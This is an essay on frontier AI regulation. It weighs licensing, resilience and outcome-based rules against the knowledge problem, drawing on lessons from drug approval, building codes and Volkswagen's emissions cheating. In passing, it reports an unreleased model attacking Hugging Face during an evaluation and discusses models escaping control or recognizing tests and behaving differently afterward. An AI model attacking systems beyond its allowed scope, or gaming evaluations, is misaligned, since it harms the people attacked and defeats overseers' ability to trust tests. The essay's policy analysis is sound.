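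Howard then argues that if AI levels off, licensing will be unnecessary and may give some firms an undeserved advantage, which he calls a shame but one "we can live with." If AI instead becomes the most powerful technology in history, he argues, licensing will confine it to a few companies and to whoever steals from or infiltrates them. He fears these groups could become stronger than any state. He would rather make powerful models open to everyone, regulate risky uses such as medicine, require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and protect that infrastructure directly.

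Howard argues that governments should regulate use and leave development alone, on the grounds that a model can't hurt anyone until somebody uses it. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face makes this hard to maintain, because OpenAI's models carried it out during an evaluation. Howard could reasonably answer that running a model with access to tools already counts as use. But then the risky use can take place inside the developer's laboratory, before any customer is involved, and a rule about customers' uses will miss it.

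Howard was also more confident that AI would develop slowly than events have justified. He wrote that "we have time," citing an estimate that the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 was below 1 percent. Few people who follow AI would defend that estimate now. But his worry about concentrated power doesn't depend on it, and faster progress makes that worry more pressing.

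Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach similar conclusions from a calmer starting point. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) argues that AI resembles electricity or the internet, that it will transform the economy over decades, and that people can keep control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor object to what they call nonproliferation, meaning any policy that limits how many people can get powerful AI, including licenses to build or distribute models.

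Narayanan and Kapoor object to licensing AI models because the knowledge needed to build them is already widespread and criminals can ignore the law. They also argue that when a market has only a few models, one weakness can affect many users, much as computer worms in the 2000s could spread widely because so many people ran Microsoft Windows. And when only a few companies have the best models, only their researchers can study the dangers in depth. Narayanan and Kapoor would put defenses at the later steps an attack depends on. A would-be bioterrorist who has learned a recipe from an AI still needs materials and equipment, and governments can restrict those wherever the recipe came from.

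Neither author opposes regulation in general. They praise existing controls on medical devices, want developers to report more about risks and failures, and reject the supposed trade-off between regulation and innovation. They also argue that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a moral version of the burden of proof, and it would apply even if a regulator were right about the danger but couldn't yet justify that belief to others.

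### Errors that nobody can undo

All these writers assume that society can correct a mistake after it happens. The main reply is that some mistakes leave nobody able to correct anything.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized this reply in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that, by default, destroys the civilization that discovers it. Nuclear weapons are hard to make, but Bostrom asked readers to imagine that anyone could have made one from simple materials. Trial and error would then have been useless, because the first errors would have destroyed cities and nobody could have undone the invention.

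The law professor Cass Sunstein gave a more practical version in "Irreversible and Catastrophic" (2006). When officials can't say how likely a grave and permanent harm is, Sunstein thinks it can be worth giving something up to keep the chance of preventing it until they learn more, as an investor pays for an option. He thought there should be limits on how much to give up, and he noted that precautions can cause permanent losses too. Such a delay is worthwhile only if people use it to learn. If, as claimed, people learn about AI mainly by releasing it, a delay would limit what they learn, although they could still learn something from laboratory tests and small releases.

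Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) recognized early, in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, that if the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause catastrophe, "we would need to anticipate difficulties from which we could not recover." The disagreement is over whether AI puts society in that position. Short, reviewing *Searching for Safety*, similarly asked whether people had passed environmental "tipping points" from which nature could not recover, and how anyone could be sure they had not.

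Many AI harms can be undone. Hospitals can restore their records after an attack, and a company that keeps a model on its own servers can withdraw it. A developer that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download cannot take them back, so prior review makes more sense for that kind of release. Open release, the policy Howard prefers, is therefore the most exposed to Bostrom's objection. Howard is surely right that most people would use a powerful model to create and to protect, but if one user could do irreversible damage, their good intentions would help only if they could stop that user in time.

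Narayanan and Kapoor call the worst case, in which an AI system escapes human control with catastrophic results, a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research could show the true risk to be zero. They give the example of an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth, until more measurements showed the true risk to be zero. The example is good, but astronomers were right to track the asteroid while the risk was still uncertain. Narayanan and Kapoor add that companies will not trust a system with important decisions until it has behaved well in less important settings. The July 2026 attack began in a less important setting. The damage was recoverable and OpenAI tightened its controls afterward, so resilience worked that time. But the incident shows that a trial can go wrong before anyone has decided to rely on the system.

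The defenders' strongest answer is that central control can itself be an irreversible mistake. Howard thinks that once a few companies or officials hold a technology more powerful than anything else in society, no one else will be able to take it from them. Bostrom's own remedies included much more surveillance and stronger global governance, and he recognized a related danger, that a tyrant could use both.

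How hard such controls are to reverse depends a good deal on the kind of control. Howard supports his fear by citing leaded gasoline, a harmful solution that profit kept in place for decades. But that was a commercial product, and by his own account safer substitutes arrived only when legislators stepped in. American restrictions on encryption software are a better test. In the 1990s the government imposed export controls, proposed secret access for itself, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer. Narayanan and Kapoor recount in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, that court rulings and executive action eventually rolled these restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking. The episode shows how much harm a restriction can do, and also that governments can repeal one. Howard's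 scenario would be harder to reverse because the people holding power would also hold the technology needed to keep it. But it requires AI to become enormously powerful, in which case releasing it to everyone could be catastrophic too.

### A comparison in numbers

A simple calculation separates the knowledge problem from the argument about catastrophe. The figures are invented and serve only as an illustration.

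Suppose a government can either let developers release models and correct the harmful ones afterward, or require approval before release. Let p be the chance that a model is harmful, and L the loss it causes before anyone corrects the harm. Let D be the loss from holding back a safe model, and m the share of harmful models the reviewer misses.

Releasing first costs pL per model on average. Approval first costs pmL, for the harmful models that the reviewer lets through, plus (1 − p)D, for the safe ones that have to wait. Approval is therefore better when

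p(1 − m)L > (1 − p)D.

The left side is the harm that review prevents, and the right side is what it costs. With p at 1 percent and D at 5, the results are:

| Share missed (m) | Loss from a harmful model (L) | Harm prevented | Cost of waiting | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 5 | 4.95 | Nearly equal |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 1 | 4.95 | Release first |
| 0.9 | 100,000 | 100 | 4.95 | Approval first |
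| 0.5 | 500 | 2.5 | 4.95 | Release first |

The knowledge problem is mainly a claim about m. If safety knowledge is scattered, unspoken or still undiscovered, reviewers will miss many harmful models, and in the second row they miss so many that approval isn't worthwhile. Narayanan and Kapoor give an example of how testing before use can fail. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice, partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. An outside reviewer with real hospital records might have noticed this before the sale, so the example is stronger evidence against developers' own testing than against outside review. Models whose makers never apply for a license also count toward m, since the reviewer never sees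 them.

The catastrophe argument concerns the size of the loss, L. In the third row, the reviewer knows as little as in the second, but approval is much the better policy because the loss is so large. Approval would be justified even if the reviewer caught only about one harmful model in 200. Showing that regulators know very little therefore does not show that approval is a bad policy for models that could cause a catastrophe.

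The last row represents resilience. If better backups and faster repairs cut the loss from 1,000 to 500, a review that was barely worthwhile is no longer worthwhile. Better defenses also reduce the damage from models a reviewer misses, which is the best part of Wildavsky's case. But they can replace approval only for losses that people can reduce.

The catastrophe argument is weak because a large enough loss, L, can justify almost anything. If the probability p is one in a million and L is 100 billion, the same poor reviewer would prevent an average harm of 10,000 per model. Wildavsky and Wildavsky compare the extreme form of precaution to Pascal's wager, which holds that even a small chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. Besides a large estimate of the loss, a supporter of licensing needs some evidence that the catastrophe is possible and that review would make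 it less likely.

Howard's objection adds a term qL to the expected loss from approval, where q is the chance that approval itself causes a permanent loss as large as L. In the third row, the advantage of approval is about 95, so a q of just under one in a thousand per model would cancel it. Nobody knows whether q is that high. It would probably be lower if any company could get a license by passing a published test than if officials granted licenses to a chosen few.

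Narayanan and Kapoor reject estimating p and L as a basis for policy. An insurer can price the risk of car accidents from a long record of similar ones, but there is no such record for AI catastrophes, and forecasters' guesses often differ by factors of ten or more. They would choose policies that do some good, or at least no harm, even if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. That is good advice where such policies exist, but it can't settle every case. A government that declines to estimate p and L still has to allow or block a model's release, and either choice amounts to a rough guess about them.

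### The argument after June 2026

On June 12, 2026, ten days after the executive order that disclaimed any mandatory license, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to the Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026), the controls barred foreign nationals from using either one, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it could not reliably tell who was foreign. AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* reports that the department lifted the controls on June 30.

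Thierer's response was about political targeting and had little to do with dispersed knowledge. R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) quotes him saying that the administration's priority had apparently become "taking down Anthropic" and warning about the treatment of politically unfavored companies. R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (2026) reports that he and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute also objected to the "escalation of government intervention," in terms meant to persuade even people who dislike Anthropic's views on regulation. An official who knows a model is safe can still block it to punish its maker. More expertise would not prevent that, but published conditions and a right of appeal might.

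By September he was arguing against a much stronger proposal. The bill summarized in Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would ban AI systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and pause advanced development until a new federal regulator has clear rules in place. Thierer and Nicholas Thielman attack it in R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), citing its prison sentences of up to 20 years and a projected $10.3 trillion of AI construction between 2025 and 2032. The construction figure gives some idea of how much a long pause would disrupt. But it isn't an estimate of D, because it measures what companies expect to spend, and a pause would postpone some of the resulting benefits without destroying them.

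Narayanan and Kapoor have conceded more, judging in a 2026 essay written before the June order that a voluntary program of testing before release would be fairly mild and might give defenders time to prepare. They would demand a stronger justification the more of these conditions a policy meets: it acts on predicted harm, it burdens people not directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The June export controls appear to meet all three. A licensing statute passed by Congress would avoid the third, though Narayanan and Kapoor would still expect it to grow stricter as powerful models became cheaper and easier to obtain.

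Narayanan and Kapoor think such restrictions can delay the spread of a dangerous ability by a few months at most, and that governments should put the effort into resilience instead. A few months could help a hospital a good deal if it uses the time to repair its software, but very little if it has no money for repairs. They admit that schools, hospitals and small agencies are poorly defended and that the US government has done little about it.

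In November, Kapoor and Narayanan announced a new research organization with Rishi Bommasani. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) now take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and plan to measure progress toward it. They grant that slowing the pace of change can buy valuable time. But they still expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want resilience, which they call the most neglected defense, to become central.

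## The case for licensing frontier AI

Supporters of licensing largely agree with their critics that officials know too little about the most capable AI models. They say the companies that build the models know too little as well. They conclude that a company should have to find out whether its model is dangerous before selling it, and that few companies will do this thoroughly unless the sale depends on it.

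### How the proposal arose

When Altman testified in May 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked him what rules he would write. Altman proposed a licensing agency, safety standards, and audits by independent experts. The standards would include tests for specific dangerous abilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape. He also asked the senators not to slow down small companies, researchers and open-source projects. OpenAI would have been among the first companies to need a license, and critics suspected Altman of wanting to keep out competitors.

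Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) developed the idea further. Its 24 listed authors came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, universities and research institutes, though being listed did not mean endorsing every claim. The paper gave three reasons for regulating frontier models: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers can't reliably stop people from misusing a model after release, and a model's abilities can spread quickly to others. Unexpected abilities are a knowledge problem for the developer as well as the regulator, so they weaken any argument that relies on the developer knowing best.

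Licensing is only one of the options in the paper. Regulators would first need a process for writing and revising safety standards, and registration and reporting rules that let them see what developers are doing. A government could then enforce the standards by punishing violations afterward, or by requiring a license to release a model and perhaps to train one.

Under the proposed standards, a developer would assess a model's dangerous abilities and how well people can control it, let outside experts examine the model, and follow a standard procedure that ties release to the assessed risk. The developer would repeat the assessment if important new information appeared after release. Anderljung and colleagues suggested stricter standards for future frontier models, such as avoiding large jumps in ability between generations and using state-of-the-art alignment techniques, which are methods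 for making a model behave as its developers intend. Most of these standards require evidence or a procedure. The alignment standard is closer to a prescriptive rule, but its requirements would change as the field improved.

The paper warns that a badly balanced system could overregulate and stifle innovation, or move too slowly to keep up with AI. It also says that its definition of a frontier model, one that "could" have sufficiently dangerous abilities, is too imprecise for a law, and suggests starting with models trained on very large amounts of computing power. This is a serious gap in a licensing proposal, because the definition determines which developers have to stop and wait.

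### How approval would run

*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a complete approval process for AI, adapted mainly from the way the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. For the developer of a model that can attack hospital computers, the process would run as follows:

1. Entry. The developer plans a training run that will use more computing power than a set threshold, so it has to apply.
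2. Permission to train. The developer submits details of the model, a timeline for training, and estimates of how the model's abilities will grow. It also has to show that the agreed safety and security measures are in place. Training cannot begin until the regulator authorizes it.
3. Agreement on tests. While the regulator monitors the training, it lists the requirements that the model must meet before release, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one. One requirement might be that novices using the model break into hardly more systems than novices without it. The developer would then propose how many novices to recruit and which systems they should attack.
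4. Tests. After training, the developer runs the experiments, and the regulator verifies them and judges whether the results meet the requirements.
5. Release. If they do, the regulator issues a "deployment card," which states the conditions for legal release, and instructions for keeping the model safe afterward.

The developer may not train the model if the regulator refuses authorization, or release it if the finished model fails a requirement. A refusal need not be final. When the FDA turns down a drug, it sends the company a letter listing the deficiencies, and the company can address them and reapply. An AI developer could similarly strengthen its filters and repeat the test with novices.

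A developer could keep using a rejected model internally, which *Certified Safe* treats as one of the main enforcement problems, and thieves could steal it. These risks are a good reason to begin the licensing process before training, as the attack on Hugging Face by an unreleased model also suggests.

*Certified Safe* calls the FAA's process remarkably successful because only two people died in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024. In January 2025, however, a collision between an airliner and an Army helicopter near Washington killed 67 people. The count also leaves out crashes abroad, including two in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people on Boeing 737 MAX airliners, which the FAA had certified. Boeing later admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the agency about the flight-control software involved in the crashes. Certification has probably made flying much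 safer, but it depends heavily on applicants telling the truth.

### Evidence that would not otherwise exist

The best answer supporters of licensing have to the knowledge problem is that a regulator can require applicants to produce the knowledge it lacks, as drug regulators do.

*Certified Safe* recounts that in 1937 an American company sold a liquid form of a common strep drug after checking its flavor, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. The liquid contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. In 1938 Congress made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, and in 1962 it also required clinical trials for safety and effectiveness.

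The 1962 law followed the thalidomide disaster, in which a sedative caused severe birth defects, mostly outside the United States. Frances Kelsey, the FDA officer who reviewed the American application, did not know that the drug harmed unborn children. But she found the company's evidence inadequate and kept asking for more, until news of the birth defects arrived and the company withdrew the application. Kelsey could protect the public without knowing how to make a safer sedative, because she recognized weak evidence and had the power to make the company wait.

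The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues in *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the FDA, that the agency's power to keep drugs off the market also shaped how scientists and companies thought about testing them. Companies organized their research around the trials the FDA expected, including controlled trials, which compare patients who take a drug with similar patients who don't. The FDA gave companies a strong reason to pay for controlled trials, though it had not invented them.

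A later review suggests that, without that requirement, the market had failed to identify many ineffective drugs. After 1962 the FDA re-examined the drugs it had allowed onto the market since 1938 without proof that they worked. By 1984 it had dealt with about 3,400 products and judged more than 1,000 ineffective, including some that doctors had prescribed for decades. Ordinary use is a poor test of a medicine because many patients recover anyway and can't tell what helped. It may be a poor test of AI safeguards too, since a hospital that nobody has attacked can't tell whether the safeguards protected it or no criminal tried.

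A license could change an AI developer's incentives in the same way. In the earlier example, a $2 million safeguard would prevent $30 million of expected harm to hospitals, but a developer that expects to bear only 3 percent of the harm would save just $900,000 by installing it. If the developer had to show that the safeguard works before releasing a model that would earn $100 million, it would spend $2 million on the safeguard and another $3 million on the experiment to test it, and the regulator would learn whether the safeguard works.

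Requiring experiments before approval answers some parts of Hayek's argument better than others. It works well for tacit knowledge, which experiments can reveal. It helps less with dispersed knowledge, since a developer probably knows no more than the regulator about the old machines in a small hospital. For undiscovered knowledge, it leads to discoveries before release, but only about questions somebody thought to ask.

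Applicants also want to pass, which can conflict with finding out how dangerous their model is. A developer that designs its own experiment could make its model look safer by recruiting novices with little interest in hacking and giving them only an afternoon. So it matters that the regulator in *Certified Safe* helps plan the experiments before anyone has seen the results.

### Whether AI has an accepted test

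Congress could demand controlled drug trials in 1962 because researchers already knew how to run them. British researchers had published a randomized trial of streptomycin, a tuberculosis drug, in 1948. Requiring approval for AI models would work only if developers had a comparable way to show that a model is safe.

For some dangers, tests come close to giving regulators the knowledge that licensing requires. A controlled trial can compare novices who have the model with novices who don't, and another team can repeat it. Testers can also attack a safety filter and count how often they get past it. These tests can miss a danger, since a more determined attacker may succeed where the testers failed, but a reviewer can ask for more attempts or better testers.

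Showing that a very capable model will behave well outside of tests is much harder, because a model that recognizes a test could pass it and then act differently. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe, "even in theory." Westover therefore expects safety cases, the structured arguments that developers would submit, to be confusing and controversial, and predicts that reviewers would approve dangerous models because of strong pressure to keep going.

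Supporters of government control admit much of this. Anthropic (2026) says in its June framework that a mature system of independent evaluation does not yet exist. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks that disputed judgment calls are unavoidable given the current state of the science. Lifland, who like Westover writes for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, still wants the government to be able to block models, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh risks to the public against their own benefits.

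Reviewers have fairly sound evidence for judging kinds of misuse that testers can reproduce, but weak evidence for judging whether a model will escape human control. If a law demanded proof of safety against both, reviewers could either refuse every sufficiently capable model, which would make the license a ban, or accept weak evidence and give the public false assurance. People who think the danger is extreme may not mind a ban. Lifland, for example, would like to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown. But supporters of licensing who want AI to keep advancing need much better tests.

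Regulators might be able to start before the tests are good. The 1938 drug law gave the FDA only 60 days to reject a drug and did not let it require tests of effectiveness, yet it was a useful start. *Certified Safe* similarly proposes that agencies and companies begin improving their tests and defining the conditions for release now, so that approval can work later. But Congress took 24 years to strengthen the drug law, and AI is changing far too quickly for a delay that long.

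### Amodei's five elements

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is now the most prominent executive asking for something close to a license. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June he compared AI with cars, airplanes and drugs, and wanted the government to block or reverse the release of models that fail to meet high standards of safety. On November 30 he went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law with five elements:

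| Element | What the law would do | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Make companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents | Demands evidence |
| Testing and auditing | Require tests by government agencies or third parties they license, and let the government block releases, training or internal use that would put the public at unacceptable risk | Demands evidence and adds a power to block |
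| Embedded evaluators | Give outside evaluators roughly the access that an employee has | Demands evidence and prescribes how evaluators get it |
| Speed limit | Impose a wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company may use a much more capable model to improve future ones | Limits speed |
| Pacing the frontier | Block models that reach certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety and security | Limits speed, depending on the evidence |

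None of these elements prescribes a technique for making a model safe. The rule on embedded evaluators does prescribe a method of inspection, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, compares to bank supervision, where examiners work on site. Embedding evaluators is also a sensible response to the problem of tacit knowledge, because an evaluator who spends months among a company's engineers can notice things that nobody would think to write in a report.

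According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), the mandatory tests would cover biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other risks to national security. Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" for decisions to block a model, so that officials can't make them arbitrarily or in secret. But a power to block differs slightly from a license, because the developer may go ahead unless the government acts. Parekh thinks the testing and pacing elements together come close to a license to train. That would be right if the law made developers wait for the test results. If it didn't, a slow agency could act too late to block anything.

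The speed limit requires the least knowledge. An agency has to decide which models are much more capable than earlier ones and how long the wait should be, but it doesn't have to know what makes a model safe. The delay would also give people time to learn more about each model. Lifland estimates, with high uncertainty, that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic has started with a voluntary wait of 14 days.

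Pacing the frontier requires the most knowledge, because the agency must measure a model's abilities and judge whether its safeguards have kept up. Parekh reports that Amodei had also considered limiting the computing power that companies use for research on new capabilities, but now prefers thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer. Lifland is more hopeful about limits on computing power. These limits also slow harmless research, but inspectors could enforce them without judging whether any particular model is safe.

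One option in Anthropic's June framework would reduce what an agency must know in a different way, by forbidding it to act on its own assessment of the risk. The agency could step in only if a developer had not published the required reports, if the outside evaluator was unqualified or lacked enough time or access, or if the developer or evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe. Evaluators would then make most of the hard judgments. Anthropic worries that companies would shop around for lenient evaluators, and suggests that the government rate them and assign the best ones to developers at random.

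Amodei doesn't want his law to replace other forms of control. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him as saying that companies obeying it should still be liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, and that states should be free to go further in most areas.

Amodei has a large financial interest in these rules. Lotz (2026) points out in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei published the outline less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already objected to an earlier Amodei essay on the grounds that Anthropic was winning the race he proposed to slow. Rules that bind every leading company would hold back Anthropic's rivals too. But the outline would also let the government stop Anthropic's own training runs, which is a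 large concession for a newly public company. Support from people without that financial interest is better evidence. Lifland, who thinks the outline doesn't go nearly far enough, supports the risk assessments, the mandatory testing and the embedded evaluators.

### Whether an agency could do the work

A regulator might have a good idea of what to require and still be unable to put it into practice. Guha and colleagues ask of any AI rule whether complying with it would substantially reduce the harm at a reasonable cost, and whether anyone could comply at all. They doubt that licensing does well on either criterion.

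Their main example is biological weapons. In a widely reported 2023 exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students without scientific training used chatbots for an hour and got the names of four potential pandemic pathogens and explanations of how to make them. Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia. Licensing AI models might therefore do little to reduce the danger, and governments might achieve more by controlling laboratories and raw materials, as Narayanan and Kapoor also argue. They also recall a similar panic over synthetic biology in 2010, after which the predicted disasters did not happen.

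Other objections concern the agency itself. It is hard to write one safety standard for general-purpose models because they have so many applications. Some goals also conflict. For example, better privacy protection can make it harder to check a model for discrimination. In 2024, Guha and colleagues thought no federal agency was in a position to audit AI or had the resources to do so, and they doubted that private auditors would be independent. They advised against creating a super-agency and preferred to start with reporting of harmful incidents and better oversight of auditors.

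Supporters can answer the first objection with newer evidence, at least for hacking. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* reports that Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. People could not have learned of these vulnerabilities from Wikipedia. For other dangers, a regulator could settle the dispute by requiring developers, as a condition of approval, to measure what their models add to the tools people already have.

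Supporters of licensing can answer the objection about standards by limiting licensing to fewer harms. Anthropic's framework covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make these worse. An agency limited to those risks wouldn't have to balance privacy against discrimination, although other laws would then have to deal with both. Anderljung and colleagues likewise saw frontier regulation as only one part of AI policy.

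As for resources, *Certified Safe* argues that a regulator would have few dangerous models to examine because training one costs so much, and that the stages it proposes match how companies already develop models. Private evaluators could do some of the work. Anthropic would bar them from having any financial interest in the developer and suggests paying them from a common fund, which is a reasonable answer to concerns about their independence.

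The number of applicants will stay small only if the licensing threshold stays high. Guha and colleagues doubt that registration criteria based on features such as computing power track risk, and both *Certified Safe* and Anthropic admit that computing power is an imperfect measure. Developers can estimate it before training starts, but as training becomes more efficient, dangerous models may need less computing power and fall below the threshold. Lowering the threshold would bring in more companies and many harmless models, and the agency would need a much larger staff. Anthropic suggests that the law might eventually use a threshold based on what a model can do, but then someone would have to test a model to find out whether it needed a license.

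## Rules that set the result or demand a plan, and leave the method open

Outcome-based and management-based rules avoid part of the knowledge problem because they let developers choose the safeguards. Governments have used both kinds in other industries for decades, with some expensive failures.

### The conditions for each kind of rule

Outcome-based rules date back at least to the Code of Hammurabi, a Babylonian law of nearly 4,000 years ago that required builders to make walls solid without telling them how. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2004), a summary of a workshop of regulators and researchers, gives a modern example. A rule could require a railroad to keep plants beside the track from becoming a fire hazard, or to keep them at least three feet away. The first leaves inspectors to judge what counts as a hazard, while the second is easy to check but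 requires whoever writes it to know beforehand that three feet is enough.

Several people at the workshop thought outcome-based rules were probably better than prescriptive ones in the vast majority of cases, because they let firms look for cheaper methods and adopt new ones. But Coglianese and colleagues searched for a systematic study comparing the results of the two kinds of rule and found none, so the preference rested on theory and individual cases.

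Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, offer a way to choose between the kinds of rule. They consider whether the government can measure the result at a reasonable cost, and whether the regulated firms are similar and use technology that stays much the same over time:

| | Firms are similar and technology is stable | Firms differ or technology changes quickly |
|---|---|---|
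| **Result is easy to measure** | Prescriptive or outcome-based | Outcome-based |
| **Result is hard to measure** | Prescriptive | Management-based |

Frontier AI changes so quickly that it suits rules that leave the method open. The type of rule depends on the danger. An outcome-based rule could work for hacking, which testers can measure, but loss of control has no comparable test and so calls for a management-based rule.

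Food safety shows why a regulator might want such rules. American meat inspectors used to examine carcasses by sight and smell, which doesn't reveal bacteria. Laboratory tests do, but perishable meat sometimes has to leave the plant before the results arrive. Plants also differ so much that no single method suits them all. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began requiring each meat and poultry company to work out where contamination could occur in its own plant, set limits at those points, monitor them, and correct any failures.

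This approach relies on companies knowing their own risks better than the government does, which they usually do. Companies must also be willing to look for risks and admit to them, and Coglianese and Lazer use a calculation to show why they may not be. Suppose a company that studies its own plant has a 10 percent chance of finding a change that would save it $1 million. The study is worth $100,000 on average, so the company will do it if it costs less than that. If there is also a 10 percent chance of finding a hazard that the regulator will make the company fix for $2 million, the average value falls to minus $100,000, and the company is better off not doing the study. An AI developer that has to fix every danger it finds in testing has the same reason to test lightly. The regulator therefore has to require the study as well as the repair, and check that the company did the study properly.

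The early years of the food program suggest that this checking is hard. The FDA, which was responsible for fish, visited each processor only once a year, and in about half the visits the product line it had chosen to inspect wasn't running. Three years after the rule took effect, most fish processors' plans still didn't comply with it. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant, but they could judge only whether a company followed its plan, not whether the plan was any good. Officials in its two largest inspection offices thought they might need another five years to review all the plans. So even when companies know their own risks, the regulator needs people who can recognize a bad plan.

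Some planning rules work with little enforcement. Massachusetts requires companies that use large amounts of toxic chemicals to write plans for using less, but doesn't require them to carry the plans out. In one survey, about 80 percent of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they had planned anyway. But using fewer chemicals often saves money. An AI developer that would bear only a small share of the harm from an attack on a hospital has much less reason to carry out an expensive plan voluntarily.

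### New Zealand's leaky buildings

In 1993 New Zealand replaced its detailed building rules with a code that stated the results a building had to achieve. Layton writes in *Regulating the Building Industry* that the government wanted cheaper and more inventive construction. Builders could still use approved methods, or propose an "alternative solution" and show that it met the code. Private certifiers could now compete with local councils to approve the work.

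Mediterranean-style houses became popular soon afterward. They had no eaves, and their outer walls were covered in a continuous layer of fiber cement, stucco or plaster-coated polystyrene. New Zealand is wetter than the Mediterranean, and wind drove rain into the cracks and joints. Many of the walls had no cavity to let the water drain, so the trapped water rotted the timber frames, which after 1995 were often untreated. In 2009 the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that between 22,000 and 89,000 homes were affected. It considered 42,000 the most likely number, and estimated that repairs and related expenses for that many homes would cost NZ$11.3 billion.

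The people who approved these houses couldn't tell how well the new walls would perform, according to May (2004), in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes*. The code said too little about keeping out moisture, and the national building authority gave councils and certifiers little guidance on new methods. Developers could also build where the council was lenient, or choose a private certifier instead. May describes the result as a race to the bottom. Inspectors have to approve a wall when it is new, but it must keep out water for decades, so they need a good way to predict how it will age. New Zealand had dropped the requirement to use known methods without making sure anyone could judge the new ones.

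May blames the crisis on weak accountability, including poorly trained certifiers and a naive faith that the market would correct bad building, and does not conclude that outcome-based rules caused it. Similar walls leaked in Vancouver and parts of the United States, where the officials who wrote more prescriptive codes hadn't foreseen the problem either. But New Zealand let the problem grow, while Vancouver stopped builders from using the method until Canada had updated its code.

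The repair bill also overstates the damage done by the reform. Layton points out that NZ$11.3 billion in 2008 prices is only about NZ$5.6 billion in the prices of 1991, when Parliament passed the law. A fair assessment would also leave out any leaks that would have occurred under the old rules and count the savings from cheaper construction. Layton thinks it is just conceivable that the reform did more good than harm. New Zealand replaced the system in 2004, and *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*, a study of the failure, describes the new system as still performance-based but more conservative.

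### Engines built to pass the test

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits how much pollution a car may emit and lets the manufacturer decide how to stay under the limit. Unlike New Zealand's certifiers, who had no good test for the new walls, EPA had a test for car exhaust, but Volkswagen cheated on it. EPA's *Volkswagen Violations* explains that the company installed software in its diesel cars that detected when a car was being tested and turned the full pollution controls on only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of them in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

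The regulators failed to notice the problem for years, and learned of it only because a small nonprofit paid a university researcher to test two Volkswagens on the road, according to The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*.

They had also had a warning in the 1990s, when makers of heavy truck engines programmed their engines to meet the limits at the speeds and loads used in the official test, but to save fuel and pollute more on long drives. Coglianese and Nash report in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* that these engines released more than a million extra tons of nitrogen oxides and may have contributed to over 4,100 early deaths. The manufacturers disputed that they had broken the rules but agreed in 1998 to pay $83 million.

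A test can also mislead when nobody is trying to cheat. American regulators first tested airbags with crash dummies the size of an average man. The airbags that passed saved many people, but they also killed children and small adults in otherwise minor accidents. Regulators later required dummies of several sizes.

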